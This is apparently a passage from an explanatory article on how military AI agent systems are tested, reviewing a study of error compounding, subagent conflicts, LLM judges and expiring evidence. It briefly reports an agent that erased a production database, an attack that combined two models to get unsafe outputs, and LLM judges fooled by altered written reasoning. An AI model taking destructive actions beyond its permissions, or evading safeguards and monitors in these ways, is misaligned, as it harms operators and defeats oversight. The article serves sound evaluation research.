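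The agent's choice of sources also makes test results harder to explain. If testers weaken the radar to measure its importance, the agent may query aircraft more often, and the score will reflect both changes. A commander may care only about the combined effect, but a developer who wants to fix a weakness needs to separate the two effects. A log of every query would help.

### Three subagents and one plan

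In another scenario, an agent receives a campaign objective and drafts courses of action. It delegates supply planning, strike options and reconnaissance to three subagents, then combines their results.

The three results may each be sound but conflict with one another. Suppose the strike plan has aircraft leaving a northern airfield at 06:00. The supply plan has their fuel going to a southern airfield, where they were yesterday, and the reconnaissance plan schedules the strike planners' photographs of the target for 09:00, after the aircraft have left. Each subagent would pass a test on its own, because the fault exists only in the combined plan. In a human headquarters, officers from the three sections would probably have found the fault when they discussed their plans, but the coordinating agent has replaced that discussion.

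This clash would be fairly easy to catch. Developers could require each subagent to fill in a standard form with the places and times it assumes, and ordinary software could compare the forms. It would be harder to catch a clash over something the form left out, such as whether a bridge can carry fuel lorries.

Testing each part of a system separately can also miss a large weakness in the whole. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe outputs less than 3 per cent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 per cent of the time by using them together. The attacker combined the models on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often cooperating agents would fail in a headquarters.

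### Twenty steps at 98 per cent

Small error rates compound over an agent's steps, as they would over the Air Force's 13 planning steps. If an agent has a 98 per cent chance of getting each step right, and errors at different steps are independent, it will complete 20 steps without error about 67 per cent of the time (0.98^20).

Real errors are not independent. One misleading source can spoil several steps of the same mission, and an early mistake in the agent's notes can affect everything after it. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time, the share of 20-step missions without an error could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if no mission contains more than one error, to 98 per cent, if all the errors fall in the same 2 per cent of missions.

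Agents and people can also correct errors along the way. Suppose a check after each step fixes three quarters of the mistakes. If the remaining errors are independent, the agent will complete about 90 per cent of missions correctly. But if the check also spoils one correct step in a hundred, the figure falls to 74 per cent. The check may fix fewer mistakes if it uses the same model as the agent, because both could make the same ones.

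Richard and colleagues describe a proposed design in which separate validation agents inspect each message before another agent uses it, and the system keeps records so it can reverse earlier actions. Such checks can catch a missing field or an impossible speed, but they could easily miss a wrong map reference that looks right. The review warns that an error may also seem more credible each time another agent repeats it.

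Testers can avoid assuming that steps are independent by counting each mission as a single trial. Suppose a force wants 95 per cent of 20-step missions to be free of errors. If steps were independent, each would have to be right about 99.74 per cent of the time, and testers would need about 1,170 error-free steps to show this with 95 per cent confidence. They could instead support the claim directly with 59 error-free missions, which take almost the same number of steps (1,180).

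The missions still have to be independent and resemble those in the theatre. If the agent keeps its notes through all 59 missions, one false note could affect many of them. If testers erase the notes before each mission, they learn only how a new agent performs. They could instead copy the notes of agents that have served with different units for different periods, and start each mission from a different copy.

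### Narrower claims that tests might support

The review finds no support in the public record for broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. It proposes ten narrower claims instead and says tests could support some of them if the methods mature.

One kind of claim covers a bounded mission. For example, a force might approve an agent to summarise ship movements in one sea area from four named sources, but not to recommend targets. The idea comes from driverless cars, whose makers state the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for and then test it across that range. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions of a war are harder to list, partly because an enemy will look for the ones that testers left out.

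Testers could check an agent's sequence of actions as well as its final answer. An agent might rely on last week's report and still give a ship's correct position because the ship had not moved. A test that scored only the answer would miss this fault. Reading thousands of action logs takes people a long time, so developers often use another language model as a judge. According to work the review cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions can raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. The reviewers therefore consider such judges better suited to sorting cases for people to examine than to certifying a system.

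Enforced constraints look more promising for the most dangerous actions. A separate program checks each action before the agent's tools carry it out, and blocks any that break a rule. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a software founder recalled that one company's agent had erased a production database. A rule that blocked deletions without a person's approval might well have prevented this. Developers can write "never reassign the screening unit within two hours of the attack" as such a rule, but "do not leave the main force exposed" would be much harder to turn into one.

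The last kind of claim concerns how much an agent's results vary from run to run. Testers repeat one task many times with the same version, tools and starting memory, and use the spread of results as a baseline. A few runs are not enough. Suppose an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs at acceptance and 15 of 20 three months later. Even if nothing had changed, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. If the results were 180 of 200 and then 150 of 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Researchers often overlook this variation. The review cites a 2026 analysis in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the run-to-run noise.

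### Evidence that expires

Because an agent can change during use, Richard and colleagues want the decision to field it to stay open to review. Each body of evidence would expire under specified conditions, and a named person or office would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They borrow from other fields, such as American medical regulation, which lets manufacturers get advance approval for a limited range of changes to a device.

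An expiry date alone would not be enough for an agent whose memory grows every day. The review suggests keeping a frozen copy of the system as the testers approved it, and regularly running a sample of real inputs through both versions. For the task group's agent, an invented notice might read:

> Test evidence for the mapping agent expires after 90 days, or immediately if anyone adds a source, tool or subagent. It also expires if the agent and its frozen copy disagree on more than 10 of 100 replayed cases. The task group's operations officer must then suspend the agent or approve its use for up to seven more days, and log the reason.

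The limit of 10 needs its own evidence. If two identical copies would disagree on six cases in 100 by chance, a weekly comparison would exceed the limit about twice a year even if nothing were wrong. A disagreement also doesn't show which version is right, because the fielded agent may have learned something useful about local shipping. The reviewers call choosing such thresholds a main unsolved problem.

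The owner needs the power to suspend the agent and something to use in its place. If the evidence expires during a battle and the staff last kept the map by hand a year ago, suspending the agent may be more dangerous than continuing to use it. A force that adopts expiry conditions should therefore practise working without the agent. It also needs someone to check whether those conditions have been met, and GAO's survey suggests that not every project has planned for that.

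### How far a review of documents can go

Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, and say that they mostly inferred the problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of the testing methods. A review of this kind can show that public testing methods depend on assumptions that agents may not meet, but not how often agents fail in a headquarters or how far their test scores differ from their performance there. In their abstract, they go further and state that test results "do not warrant the inference from tested to fielded behavior". The review supports the weaker conclusion that nobody has publicly made a sound argument for that inference. An agent could still perform in the field as it did in tests.

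The count of 240 is also less precise than it looks, because another team might have split or merged the same practices differently. Classified programmes and experienced testers may already use better methods than the public documents describe. The interviews could have revealed some of these methods, but the researchers chose participants through personal relationships, so the participants may share the researchers' outlook.

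The review assessed only one part of supervisability, the channel through which people give an agent instructions. Testing the rest requires first measuring how stable the agent is and then running experiments with people, which the reviewed documents did not cover. This is a large omission, because armed forces rely heavily on human supervision to justify using agents. An officer who approves 99 per cent of an agent's recommendations may be checking the work of a very good agent or approving out of habit. Planting known errors among the recommendations, as suggested for drone crews, would help testers tell the two apart.

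### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. The project builds on Palantir's work for the Maven Smart System and on agent-coordination software from Lumbra, a newer company. According to the announcement, the network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and it will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

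As of early December 2026, no test plan or result for Agent Network appears to be public. The programme may have classified them, and five months is a short time to test and report on such a system. But outsiders cannot tell whether the tests cover saved memory, new tools or combinations of agents, or whether commanders reject bad options.

Officials have published more about the growth of related systems. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September, up from about 50,000 in January. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that an Army cyber task force has "mapped out" an entire network-defence team of agents, though this describes a plan rather than a fielded team.

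The American Bazaar reported in spring 2026 that personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. Many of these agents probably do office work and need little testing, but reviewing 200,000 of them for an hour each would take 100 people about a year. A defence intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

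### The gap in the testing manual

DoD Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, so its specific duties may not apply to the language models that AI agents usually depend on. The Department of Defense plans to update the manual when test procedures for these models mature. The exclusion alone does not exempt an agent from testing, because the general instruction above the manual remains in effect.

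No update that removes the exclusion appears to be public. A newer manual in the same series, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), took effect in February but covers a different subject. The 2025 guidebooks from the Department of Defense are only advice on developmental tests, so they do not fill the gap either.

The exclusion made sense in 2024 because a rule that required immature test methods could have given commanders false confidence. But the Pentagon is now fielding agents before it has published operational test procedures for them. Agent Network's testers will have to choose some procedures anyway, and the operational test office could publish those as interim guidance and revise them as results come in.
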